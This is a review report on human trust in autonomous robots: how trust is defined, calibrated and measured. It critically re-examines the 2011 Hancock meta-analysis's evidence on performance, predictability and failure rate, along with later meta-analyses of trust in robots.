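# Human trust in autonomous robots: the effects of behaviour, predictability and failure rates

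## What trust in a robot means and how it is measured

Human-robot interaction is a field that draws on engineering and psychology. Its researchers study human trust in robots to learn why people give some robots too much responsibility and others too little, and how much the robots' behaviour and past performance explain the difference.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness are distinct. Suppose a woman is leaving for work and can either start her robot vacuum cleaner now or wait until the evening, when she can watch it. Last month it caught the cable of a floor lamp and pulled the lamp over. Her *trust* is an attitude, the degree to which she expects the robot to clean the floor without another accident. Her *reliance* is her behaviour, whether she starts the robot and leaves. The robot's *trustworthiness* is whether it can actually manage the flat on its own, which does not depend on what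 she thinks. She may rely on the robot despite distrusting it, because guests are coming at six. She may also trust it completely when it is not trustworthy, and come home to a broken lamp.

In this report, a robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them, at least some of the time without a person steering it. Robots are one kind of automation, which also includes autopilots, factory controllers and baggage scanners. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) lists three ways robots differ from most other automation: they move about, they often look something like a person or an animal, and they often act at a distance from the person in charge. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) adds that the general public has little experience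 of robots. It is less clear that these differences lead people to trust robots differently from other automation. Hancock and colleagues knew of few if any direct comparisons in 2011, and they took their definition of trust from research on automation.

That definition comes from two engineers, Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust requires both conditions. If the woman knew exactly what the vacuum would do all morning, she could plan around it instead of trusting it. If the flat held nothing breakable and she did not mind dust, she would have nothing to lose. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues write in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that when either condition is missing, certainty and control replace trust.

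Experimenters therefore have to put something at stake. In *Trust*, their survey of the field, Law and Scheutz (2019) describe a study by Pedersen and colleagues in which people rode in a simulated self-driving car and received a small electric shock if it crashed. The car drove the same way for everyone, but those who believed a crash would have a consequence took the wheel more often, and said they did so because they did not trust the car.

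Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if nothing prevents it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because doing so would take more effort than it saves. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, by contrast, defined trust in 1995 as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Of the 34 articles that de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, ten did not define trust and six used Lee and See's wording.

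Some sociologists doubt that "trust" is the right word. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that trust between people is a mutual commitment that exposes each side to betrayal. A robot can disappoint its owner, but it cannot betray her because it has no interests to pursue at her expense. On this view, people merely rely on robots. Reliance here means an attitude towards a tool, whereas Lee and See use the word for an action. The objection applies to anyone who measures trust in robots with a questionnaire written for marriages or friendships. It has less force against Lee and See's definition, which requires only that the person has goals, doubts and something to lose. Wacquez and colleagues end by proposing a broader notion of trust, as a practical and largely unreflective way of engaging with things, that could cover robots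 too.

### Calibration

Most of this research aims for *trust calibration*, the match between how capable a person thinks a robot is and how capable it is, rather than for more trust. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. The two match on the diagonal. The area above it is *overtrust*, which leads to misuse, where people depend on the machine for things it cannot do. The area below it is *undertrust* (Lee and See write "distrust"), which leads to disuse, where people turn down help that would have served them.

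Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where operators rejected the automated controllers. Hancock and colleagues describe a case involving a robot, an armed system called SWORD that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it because they did not trust it to function properly in dangerous situations. Whether this was undertrust depends on how SWORD would have performed under fire. Being fully operational does not establish that, so the soldiers' trust may have been well calibrated.

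Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in detail. Lee and See use *resolution* for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a robot that succeeds 60 times in 100 about as much as one that succeeds 95 times has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, the vacuum's owner might trust it on open floor but not near cables. This matters when people leave a robot unattended. Hancock and colleagues note that people who trust a robot highly may ignore it for long stretches and then struggle to understand what is happening when they check on it. People who know which obstacles give it trouble can save their attention for those.

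Researchers measure a robot's capability in units such as successes per hundred attempts, but they usually measure trust on a seven-point scale, and nobody can say which point on that scale corresponds to an 80 per cent success rate. They can show fairly easily that trust moved in the right direction after a failure, but it is harder to show that it reached the right level.

### Behaviour, predictability and failure rate

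Hancock and colleagues sort all influences on trust into robot, human and environmental ones. A *system-specific factor* is a property of the robot itself that may affect trust. These factors are either *performance factors*, which concern how the robot does its job, or *attribute factors*, which concern what it is like, for instance its appearance or personality.

Suppose a hospital has two robots that carry linen. Robot A always jams at one particular fire door, and a fifth of its trips go through that door. Its *failure rate*, the share of attempts that fail, is 20 per cent, and its *reliability*, the share that succeed, is 80 per cent. Robot B completes 95 trips in 100, and its five failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. B is much more reliable, but A is more *predictable*, meaning that a person can foresee what it will do next, whether or not that is the right thing. A porter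 who knows A can tell before each trip whether it will fail. She can prop the door open or keep the robot out of that corridor, and then leave it unsupervised. With B, her best forecast is always that the trip will succeed, which is wrong whenever B fails. If each trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure in twenty unsupervised trips is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and she cannot tell which trip to watch.

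Predictability also depends on who is doing the predicting. To a porter on her first day, A's failures look as random as B's.

*Behaviour* is broader than predictability or failure rate, and covers how fast the robot drives, how close it comes to people, whether it looks at them, and what it does after a mistake. Two robots with identical performance records can differ in all of these. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues accordingly list gaze, proximity and apologies under behaviour, and reliability and faults under performance.

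Much of the literature does not distinguish predictability from reliability. Lee and See list reliability, predictability and ability together as aspects of performance, although their table of earlier work places one author's "predictability" under how a machine operates. Questionnaires have the same problem. One widely used scale includes "predictable", "dependable" and "consistent" among the four words that make up its "reliable" score, according to the item list in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024). Robots A and B could earn the same total on those four words, one for being predictable and the other for being reliable.

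Both linen robots stay the same from week to week, but some robots change. Many robots get part of their skill from machine learning, in which a program uses data to adjust a large set of internal numbers called parameters. In *supervised learning*, the data are examples with the right answer attached, such as thousands of photographs of floors in which someone has marked the cables. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), nobody supplies the right answer. The system tries things, receives a numerical reward based on how well they turned out, and gradually learns to predict that reward or obtain more of it. A related technique, the general value function, extends the prediction to other signals. However it was trained, a system may be *frozen*, meaning that its parameters no longer change once it is in use, or it may use *continual learning*, in which they keep changing during use. A frozen robot's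 record remains a fair guide to its future as long as its surroundings stay much the same. If Robot A learned continually, it might one day get through the fire door, or begin to jam somewhere else, and the porter's knowledge of it would go out of date. Kohn and colleagues quote a definition of autonomy based on such lasting change in what a system can do. By that definition, even if a frozen robot drives around freely, it is only automation.

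### Measuring an attitude

Trust can't be observed directly, so researchers either ask people about it or infer it, and mostly they ask. Law and Scheutz reviewed 33 experimental papers from 2018 and 2019 and found that questionnaires were by far the most common instrument. In *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on the unease that almost-human machines provoke, 46 studies used self-report alone and seven measured behaviour.

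The simplest design is one questionnaire at the end of a session. The most popular published questionnaire for automation is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. Kohn and colleagues report that other researchers found it less sensitive than some alternatives and biased towards positive answers. Researchers more often write their own questions for a study, commonly a single item on how much the person trusts the system. These are quick, but their results are hard to compare across studies.

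Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI was designed for robots. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will be dependable, reliable, friendly and so on, across 40 items (14 in the short form). According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), the paper that introduced the scale gives no definition of trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes the scale as measuring chiefly a considered judgement of the system's performance, and pairs it with an industrial scale whose items are closer to feeling, such as whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy. The difference matters for research on failure, because someone who watches a robot fail three times in ten and then rates it as reliable 70 per cent of the time has reported an observation and need not have formed any attitude. When an experimenter varies the failure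 rate and measures trust with percentage items like these, part of the effect is built into the measure.

A questionnaire at the end of a session also misses changes in trust during it. If a person's trust stands at 6 out of 7 for nine minutes and drops to 2 in the tenth, when the robot hits a wall, her average over the session is 5.6, but a questionnaire filled in afterwards may record something close to 2. Repeated ratings capture these changes. Desai and colleagues had people indicate at intervals whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Researchers can use a series of ratings to compute the area under the trust curve, which covers the whole session. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar design, with repeated self-report as the main measure and behaviour as a check. However, each rating interrupts the task and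 may change how people do it.

Researchers can instead measure trust by observing what people do. Some count *takeovers*, when a person seizes control from the robot. One study in Law and Scheutz's survey counted each time someone cleared an object off a table before the robot could. Others record *compliance* with a robot's advice. Christensen and colleagues sent people blind through a maze with a robot giving directions, and timed how long they kept obeying as it became obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle. Researchers also use the trust game, which economists devised for pairs of people. A player may send money to a partner, knowing that the sum may triple on the way, and the amount sent is used as a measure of trust. A smaller group of researchers record heart rate, sweat, eye movements or brain activity, with mixed results so far.

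Behavioural measures avoid the weaknesses of self-report but have their own, because behaviour depends on more than trust. A person with too much to do may leave the robot alone because she has no attention to spare. Someone with a low opinion of the robot may still let it drive if she has less confidence in her own driving, and higher stakes can make people do the job themselves without changing their opinion of the machine. Response times are also ambiguous. A quick decision to accept a robot's advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to an alarm, on the theory that the person had stopped paying attention.

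Questionnaire and behavioural measures of trust often disagree. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both self-reported trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that on average the two were only weakly correlated across people. This is roughly what we would expect if trust is one of several causes of reliance, though noisy measures would also weaken the correlation. Kohn and colleagues advise using both kinds of measure together. At the least, a finding about what people say after a robot fails should not be treated as a finding about whether they would leave it unsupervised.

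### Competence and moral trust

A single trust score may also combine different kinds of trust. People can think a robot is skilful and still not want it to know their secrets. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, which is about whether the robot will do its task, from relation-based trust, which is about whether it is sincere and observes social norms. They found only one study that used behaviour to measure relation-based trust alone, in which Behrens and colleagues asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it their login details for a website.

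The most systematic attempt to separate trust in an agent's capacity from trust in it as a person is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Malle and Ullman (2023) summarise its development in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT*. They began with 62 words for trustworthy qualities and had people place each one on a scale between the two kinds of trust. They expected two clusters but found four. Ullman later asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into two to six groups, as they chose. About three-quarters made four or more groups, although making fewer would have been less work, and the pattern supported five qualities: reliable and competent for performance trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent for moral trust. The current version has four words for each quality, and people can answer "Does Not Fit" when a question seems not to apply, such as one about a vacuum cleaner's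 integrity.

Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), tested the earlier, four-quality version of the MDMT on 798 people online. Each read a short story about a robot at work, rated the robot, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one story a robot picked out airport passengers for searches and completed the task 7 times out of 10; a month later it managed either 10 out of 10 or only 4. Ratings of how reliable and capable the robot was moved together, as did ratings of how ethical and sincere it was. The two pairs were not fully separate, since news about the robot's reliability also shifted its moral scores somewhat. The evidence therefore supports two dimensions better than four or five. The participants also spent four minutes on a story and had nothing to lose, and on Lee and See's definition having nothing to lose removes half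 of what makes a situation one of trust. Malle and Ullman call the MDMT a measure of perceived trustworthiness, which seems more accurate than calling it a measure of trust.

### Two ways of stating an effect

Studies measure trust on many different scales, so comparing their results requires a common unit, called an *effect size*. Research on trust in robots mostly uses two, *r* and *d*.

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose five people each work with a different robot, and the robots complete 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 trips in 100. The people rate their trust at 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6 out of 7. Reliability averages 80 and trust averages 4, so the deviations from average are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for reliability, and −2, 1, 0, −1 and 2 for trust. The products of the paired deviations add up to 60. The squared deviations add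 up to 1,000 for reliability and 10 for trust, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 100. Dividing 60 by 100 gives *r* = 0.6. The square of *r*, 0.36, is the share of the variation in trust that goes along with reliability. A correlation does not by itself show what caused what.

The other measure, *d*, compares two groups. Suppose one group works with a dependable robot and rates its trust at 5.0 on average, while another works with a faulty one and gives 4.2. Within each group, the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread around the average) of 1.6. Then *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group trusts the robot more than about 69 per cent of the second group do. If the experimenter assigned the robots at random, the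 difference in trust is evidence that the robot caused it.

The two numbers are on different scales and are easy to confuse. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24.

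## The 2011 meta-analysis and the studies behind it

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, one of the first attempts to quantify what influences trust in robots, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) combined the research up to 2010 using the effect sizes *r* and *d*. They concluded that the robot itself, and above all its performance, has the largest influence on trust. Almost the same team wrote a longer technical report for the US Army Research Laboratory, which gives the same results and lists every effect size behind them in two appendices. The appendices contain very little evidence on predictability or failure rate.

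### How the team chose and sorted the studies

Hancock and colleagues searched library databases, Army reports and Google Scholar for *human-robot interaction*, *robot* and *trust*. They also followed up reference lists and asked experts from the military, industry and universities what they had missed. They drew on the literature and the experts to list factors that might affect trust, then searched again for many of these by name. Their search terms included *failure rate*, *false alarm* and *predictability*.

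The literature search produced 168 articles. The team discarded 78 that concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 that contained no data, 23 that did not treat trust as an outcome, and six that reported too little to calculate an effect size. That left 19, although only 18 are marked in the reference list as included in the analysis. Ten studies supplied 69 correlations, eleven supplied 47 experimental effects, and four of these studies supplied both.

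The meta-analysis included only studies in which the experimenter varied something and measured its effect on trust in a robot. Participants had to watch or work with the robot, which could be simulated. The team explicitly excluded studies of *decision aids*, programs that recommend a course of action to a human operator, because these are not robots.

The team divided the robot factors into performance and attributes. Performance covers behaviour, dependability, reliability, predictability, level of automation (how much the machine decides for itself), failure rates and false alarms. Attributes cover humanlike features, personality, robot type, adaptability and closeness to the person. Human factors include age, workload and self-confidence, and environmental factors include culture, communication and the kind of task. The team drew up this list before calculating anything, so it may include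 factors that somebody thought mattered but nobody had measured.

### The averages

| Factors | Average *r* (95% interval) | Studies | Average *d* (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 (none given) | 2 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
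| Human | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 (none given) | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

By the usual convention, an *r* of 0.25 or a *d* of 0.50 is a medium effect, and an *r* of 0.40 or a *d* of 0.80 is a large one. Performance has a medium-to-large effect on both measures, larger than that of any other category.

Hancock and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for the human and environmental correlations both include zero, and infer that neither kind of factor is strongly associated with trust. In their table, the human interval begins at 0.00, but the environmental one runs from 0.02 to 0.20 and so excludes zero. Elsewhere they treat an interval that excludes zero as the sign of a real effect, so by their own rule the environment has one, though a correlation of 0.11 is small. In the experiments, the environment's average effect equals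 that of the robot's attributes.

The human figure of −0.02 is harder to explain. It combines two studies. One found a difference of 0.01 between men and women. The other found that young adults trusted robots more than older adults did, and this difference of −0.88 is larger in size than any average in the table. The simple average of the two results is −0.44. The first study would need about 97 per cent of the weight to bring the average to −0.02, and the meta-analysis does not explain how that figure was calculated.

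### How many effects each factor has

Of the 69 correlations, 19 concern the robot's performance, 22 its attributes, 17 the human and 11 the environment. Of the 47 experimental effects, 15 concern the robot's performance, 20 its attributes, 4 the human and 8 the environment.

| Performance factor | Correlations | Studies | Experimental effects | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 11 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
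| Predictability | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Level of automation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The meta-analysis includes no effect sizes for failure rate or false alarms, yet Hancock and colleagues name both as examples of performance factors when they report the correlation of 0.34. In the technical report's discussion, they acknowledge that evidence on robot false alarms and failures is limited.

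The gap on failure rate is partly due to labelling, because an experimenter who varies a robot's reliability also varies its failure rate. The effects listed under reliability are therefore the evidence on failure rate, and all nine of the experimental ones come from a single doctoral dissertation. Predictability has no such substitute, because a robot can fail often and still be predictable.

### Two studies without a robot

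Both correlations for predictability, 0.48 and 0.68, come from an article on deception detection by Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004). The article almost certainly reports the experiment in Daly's 2002 master's thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, written under Biros at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The thesis's five correlations match all five that Hancock and colleagues list for the article, and the match extends beyond the second decimal place. Hancock and colleagues also converted each *r* into a *d* with the formula *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²). Two of their entries have an *r* of 0.68 but *d* values of 1.83 and 1.87, which are the values Daly's unrounded correlations of 0.6756 and 0.6839 give.

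That experiment used a desktop simulation rather than a robot. Forty Air Force officers and cadets sat at a simulated console from an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs fighters, and sent simulated planes against an attacking force. They could direct the planes by hand or accept the software's recommendations. Before the main session, half of them read that an enemy had attacked the system and that its recommendations might be unreliable. The attack was made up, because Daly had no means of tampering with the software during the session.

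Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after the main session. It had seven items on trust, three on predictability and one on dependability. The figure of 0.48 is the correlation between trust and predictability scores before the session, and 0.68 is the correlation after it. The researchers did not vary how predictable the software was. People who agreed that it was predictable also tended to agree, on the same questionnaire, that they trusted it. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

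Daly links the rise between the two occasions to the idea that trust strengthens over time. The story could also have caused it. Half the participants had just read about the attack, and if that lowered both their scores, the correlation across the whole group would go up.

The other three entries from this experiment have doubtful labels. Daly asked one question about dependability, but Hancock and colleagues list its first correlation with trust (0.57) under reliability and its second (0.69) under dependability. The entry under level of automation is Daly's correlation between trust and the share of recommendations people accepted. That share measures people's reliance, not a property of the machine.

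Reliance also depended on workload. The two groups that read about the attack ended with almost the same trust, 3.5 and 3.4 on a six-point scale, but the group with few aircraft to manage accepted 42 per cent of the recommendations, while the group with many accepted 62 per cent.

The software was a decision aid, so the team should have excluded the article under its own criteria. The technical report lists the article twice, once among the included studies and once among the rejected ones, under trust in automation.

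The largest of the 69 correlations, 0.86, comes from *Pilot Opinions of Cockpit Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1998). The team lists this correlation under level of automation. Judging by its title, the article is about autopilots and similar equipment, which are automation but not robots in the sense used here.

The performance result depends heavily on these two articles. Averaging the performance correlations within each study gives 0.62 for Biros and colleagues and 0.86 for Tenney and colleagues. The averages for the other three studies are much lower: 0.20 for Looije and colleagues' study of a robotic health assistant, 0.03 for the dissertation, and −0.44 for Kidd and Breazeal's study. Without the first two, the combined average cannot exceed 0.20 under any weighting, and with equal weights it is −0.07. The published correlation of 0.34 between performance and trust therefore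 comes mostly from people who, as far as one can tell, were not rating robots.

### Ross's experiments on reliability

The experimental evidence on performance is better, although it comes from only two studies. The larger is Ross's 2008 dissertation, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, which Hancock co-supervised.

In one of its experiments, 140 people watched five-second video clips, supposedly from an unmanned vehicle searching an office building, and had to say whether each showed a terrorist, a civilian, a bomb or an empty room. An on-screen aid gave 120 of them a suggested answer, which was right 75, 80, 85, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the time depending on the group. Nobody told them the rate. Trust, on a nine-point scale, rose with reliability (*r* = 0.29), but only the 95 and 99 per cent groups reported significantly more trust in their aid than the 75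 per cent group.

Agreement with the aid, which Ross used to measure reliance, rose more steeply (*r* = 0.66). Some of that rise would have occurred even if everyone had ignored the aid. People working without one got about 82 per cent of the clips right, and anyone who is usually right will agree more often with a more accurate aid.

The final experiment had 329 participants. Most of them watched two video feeds at once, each with its own "teammate" making recommendations. Ross randomly assigned them to teammates that were right 75 or 95 per cent of the time. Average trust was 5.59 when both teammates were at 75 per cent and 7.07 when both were at 95 per cent. The standard deviations were 1.56 and 1.43, about 1.5 combined, so *d* is 1.48 / 1.5, or roughly 1. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent caused people to report more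 trust.

Ross's experiment is weaker evidence about robots in particular, because the robots existed only as photographs next to the recommendations. A third of the participants with teammates saw pictures of a man and a woman instead, and Ross told them that the recommendations came from students. Average trust was 6.27 for the students, 6.43 for two robots of different types and 6.21 for two of the same type, and chance could easily produce differences this small. Participants seem to have responded to the accuracy of the advice in much the same way whether they thought it came from students or robots.

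Hancock and colleagues list nine effects of reliability from this dissertation. Their average is

(1.10 + 0.75 + 0.29 + 1.12 + 0.58 + 0.76 + 0.76 − 0.08 + 1.12) / 9 = 6.40 / 9 ≈ 0.71.

The second study is by Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010), who found that people on the whole trusted slower robot behaviour more than faster. Its six effects average

(0.23 + 1.41 + 0.19 + 1.54 + 1.30 − 0.26) / 6 = 4.41 / 6 ≈ 0.74.

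The experimental result for performance consists only of these two averages. The only other evidence on behaviour is a correlation of 0.20 from the health assistant study.

The dissertation also supplies nine of the correlations under reliability, and these average −0.02. The team does not say which two quantities each correlation relates. Ross's work therefore counts as showing a substantial effect of reliability in one half of the meta-analysis and no effect in the other.

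The meta-analysis does not cover some of Ross's most useful results on failure, because they concern reliance. People were less likely to accept an aid's next correct recommendation after an obvious mistake than after one that was hard to spot. They accepted the next correct recommendation 80 per cent of the time after a false alarm and 95 per cent after a miss. People's reliance on two robots with the same failure rate could therefore fall by different amounts, depending on what kinds of mistakes the robots make and how obvious those mistakes are.

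### Performance against attributes

Trust had a correlation of 0.34 with robots' performance and 0.03 with their attributes. This contrast is doubtful, because many of the attribute correlations appear to describe people rather than robots.

Ross gave participants a questionnaire about their tendency to see human qualities in things, with separate scores for extreme cases, pets, gods and a negative form of the tendency. The correlations of these scores with trust were −0.07, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. In the technical report, the first four entries from Ross's dissertation under the robot's humanlike features have the same values in the same order. Another entry, −0.29, matches Ross's figure for participants with two different robots. It seems that the four questionnaire scores, which describe the participants, went into the meta-analysis as features of the robot.

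Twelve of the 22 attribute correlations belong to this set. If we leave out the dissertation and weight the other four studies equally, the average correlation for attributes is about 0.36. The equally weighted average for performance, across all five of its studies, is 0.25. These averages are crude, since a proper meta-analysis gives more weight to larger studies, but they show that the ranking of attributes and performance depends on a few entries.

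The attribute with the most consistent experimental results is the robot's physical presence. Three studies compared a robot in the same place as the participants with one they saw remotely, and all four effects favoured the robot that was present. The effects range from 0.37 to 1.45 and average 0.97, above the 0.71 for performance.

### What the spread between studies means

Studies that measure exactly the same relationship still get different results because each has a limited number of participants. This is called *sampling error*. A common rule of thumb is that if sampling error accounts for at least 75 per cent of the spread between results, the studies can be treated as measuring one underlying effect. For the performance correlations, it accounts for about 3 per cent. The rest presumably reflects differences in what the studies measured and how, since the systems studied include an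 air-defence console and a health assistant. The highest figure for any other category is 48 per cent. Hancock and colleagues note that having few studies can also produce figures like these.

The confidence interval for performance, 0.25 to 0.43, does not account for how much the five studies disagree. It is about as narrow as one would expect from a single study of 607 people, the combined sample. The team gives a variance of 0.43 for the performance correlations, which means a standard deviation of about 0.66. If we treat the five studies as a sample from all the studies that might have been done, the standard error is 0.66 / √5, or about 0.29, and the interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.92. This is a rough calculation, but an interval that wide is compatible with no relationship.

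Ranking factors by average *d* has another weakness, which more studies would not fix. The size of *d* depends on how large a difference the experimenter creates. Ross compared advisers that were right 75 and 95 per cent of the time. Comparing 94 with 95 per cent would have produced an effect close to zero, even though reliability would have mattered just as much to people. When we compare the average for reliability with the average for closeness, we are partly comparing how large a difference experimenters chose to create in each.

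The signs of some effects are also hard to interpret. A positive effect of reliability has an obvious meaning because more reliability is better than less, but for robot type or participants' nationality, the sign depends on which group the analyst puts first. The six effects that Tsui and colleagues found for robot type range from −0.94 to 0.42 and average −0.27, although several of them are large. Averaging effects with arbitrary signs makes a factor look weaker than it is, probably more so for attributes, people and settings than for reliability.

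### What the result supports

The experiments support the fairly modest conclusion that people report more trust in a source of advice that is right more often, and that their reported trust in a robot depends on how it moves and whether it is in the room. Hancock and colleagues go further, advising designers to treat a robot's performance and attributes as the primary drivers of trust. They also warn that few studies had looked at human factors, and that the weak result there does not mean people's characteristics are unimportant.

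Later writers cite the meta-analysis for the claim that trust depends on a robot's behaviour, predictability and failure rate. They include the researchers from DeepMind and the University of Alberta who ran a 2021 pilot study of trust in reinforcement-learning systems. The citation is reasonable for behaviour, though nearly all the evidence comes from one study. The meta-analysis also supports the claim about failure rate if one accepts Ross's pictured robots and treats reliability as the complement of failure rate. The evidence for predictability comes from one questionnaire about the AWACS software, so although that part of the claim may well be true, Hancock and colleagues had almost no data with which to test it.

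Hancock and colleagues also acknowledge that the studies could show little about trust in practice. Nearly all the studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire after a single interaction. The team points out that participants said whether they would trust a robot in a risky situation, or took part in a simulation, but did not have to make themselves vulnerable to a robot. It therefore calls the data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world.

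## Later meta-analyses of trust in robots, automation and AI

The 2011 analysis included too few studies to support many conclusions about individual factors. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) repeated it with more studies in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, keeping the division into robot, human and contextual factors. They found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including several that the earlier analysis had not identified. People's own characteristics therefore seem to affect trust, despite the weak result for them in 2011.

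The update's abstract gives no number of studies or effect sizes, so it cannot show whether a robot's performance still matters more than its attributes, or how much reliability, predictability, behaviour and failure each contribute. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) summarise the update as identifying both attributes and performance as key elements of trust, which is a much weaker claim than the 2011 claim that performance mattered most.

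### Four kinds of vulnerability

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, list their data study by study, so readers can see the results behind their averages. They searched for work published between January 2011 and June 2020, starting where the 2011 analysis stopped. Screening reduced 5,309 records to 85 articles, of which 21 reported enough data to include. These 21 studies supplied 36 effect sizes, expressed as *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

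McKenna and colleagues asked whether the kind of vulnerability a person faces affects trust, and two of them sorted the studies into four categories.

| What makes the person vulnerable | Studies | Average *g* (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot for a task, unsure how competent it is | 7 | 0.49 (0.13) |
| The robot asks for personal information | 4 | 0.26 (0.20) |
| An economic game with money at risk | 5 | 0.26 (0.14) |
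| A large, heavy robot close by | 3 | 0.13 (0.29) |

McKenna and colleagues used one model to test whether the averages for the four categories differed from each other, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.53). They used another to test whether the averages differed from zero, and found a significant result (*p* < 0.001), although only the first category is clearly above zero on its own. They conclude that studies of robot performance were the most likely to raise trust, and that researchers should concentrate on improving performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be.

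The second model does not support that comparison. Only the first model tested for differences between categories. An average can be clearly above zero in one category but not in another even when the two averages do not reliably differ. The first two categories differ by 0.23, with a standard error of √(0.13² + 0.20²), or about 0.24, so a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

The word "performance" is a bigger problem, because the studies in the first category mostly varied how the robot looked, spoke or behaved. One compared a tablet with a small robot as a fitness instructor (0.63), and another compared a voice alone with a sociable robot in a driving simulator (1.34). In a third, a robot helping with a railway game made either neutral comments or ones that admitted weakness (0.81). Stanton and Stevens varied where a robot looked while people played a guessing game, and found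 that people trusted it less when its gaze was constant than when it was averted (−0.55). None of these experiments compared a robot that failed often with one that failed rarely. They show that people who are unsure of a robot's competence respond to its behaviour and form.

The exception is a 24-participant experiment by Gao and colleagues that compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not. Its effect of 3.03 was the largest of the 36, and the meta-analysis team removed it as an outlier. Their table lists the learning version first, but most other rows list the baseline first, so it is unclear which version people trusted more.

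The effects most relevant to a robot's track record are in the economic games category. In two studies by Hafizoğlu and Sen, a good reputation raised trust by 0.50 compared with a bad one, and good past experience raised it by 0.32 compared with bad experience. The record in these studies concerned how fairly the robot had behaved at least as much as how well it did its job.

Sorting the studies also took some judgement. One experiment, in which a robot asked to be let into a student dormitory, appears under personal information in the text but under large robots in the table. The moderator analysis includes 15 effect sizes for personal information, but the study list contains only 13, or 12 without the outlier.

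Across all categories, the average effect was 0.36. After the team removed four outliers, it was 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.19 to 0.46. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new study would probably fall, was −0.74 to 1.45 before the removals and −0.12 to 0.78 after them. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers is controversial, and here it makes the studies look much more alike than they were.

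### Children

Stower and colleagues pooled 20 studies of children, whose average age was about eight. The robot was usually NAO, a small humanoid. Their analysis separates competence trust from social trust, much as the MDMT does. Experimenters measured competence trust by, for example, whether a child accepted the robot's name for an unfamiliar object. They measured social trust mainly by whether children confided in the robot or thought it could keep a secret.

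The studies varied so many things that Stower and colleagues recoded each comparison as one between a more machine-like and a more human-like condition. They counted a robot that made mistakes as more human-like, because earlier research had found that people see faulty robots that way. A positive effect therefore means that human-likeness raised trust.

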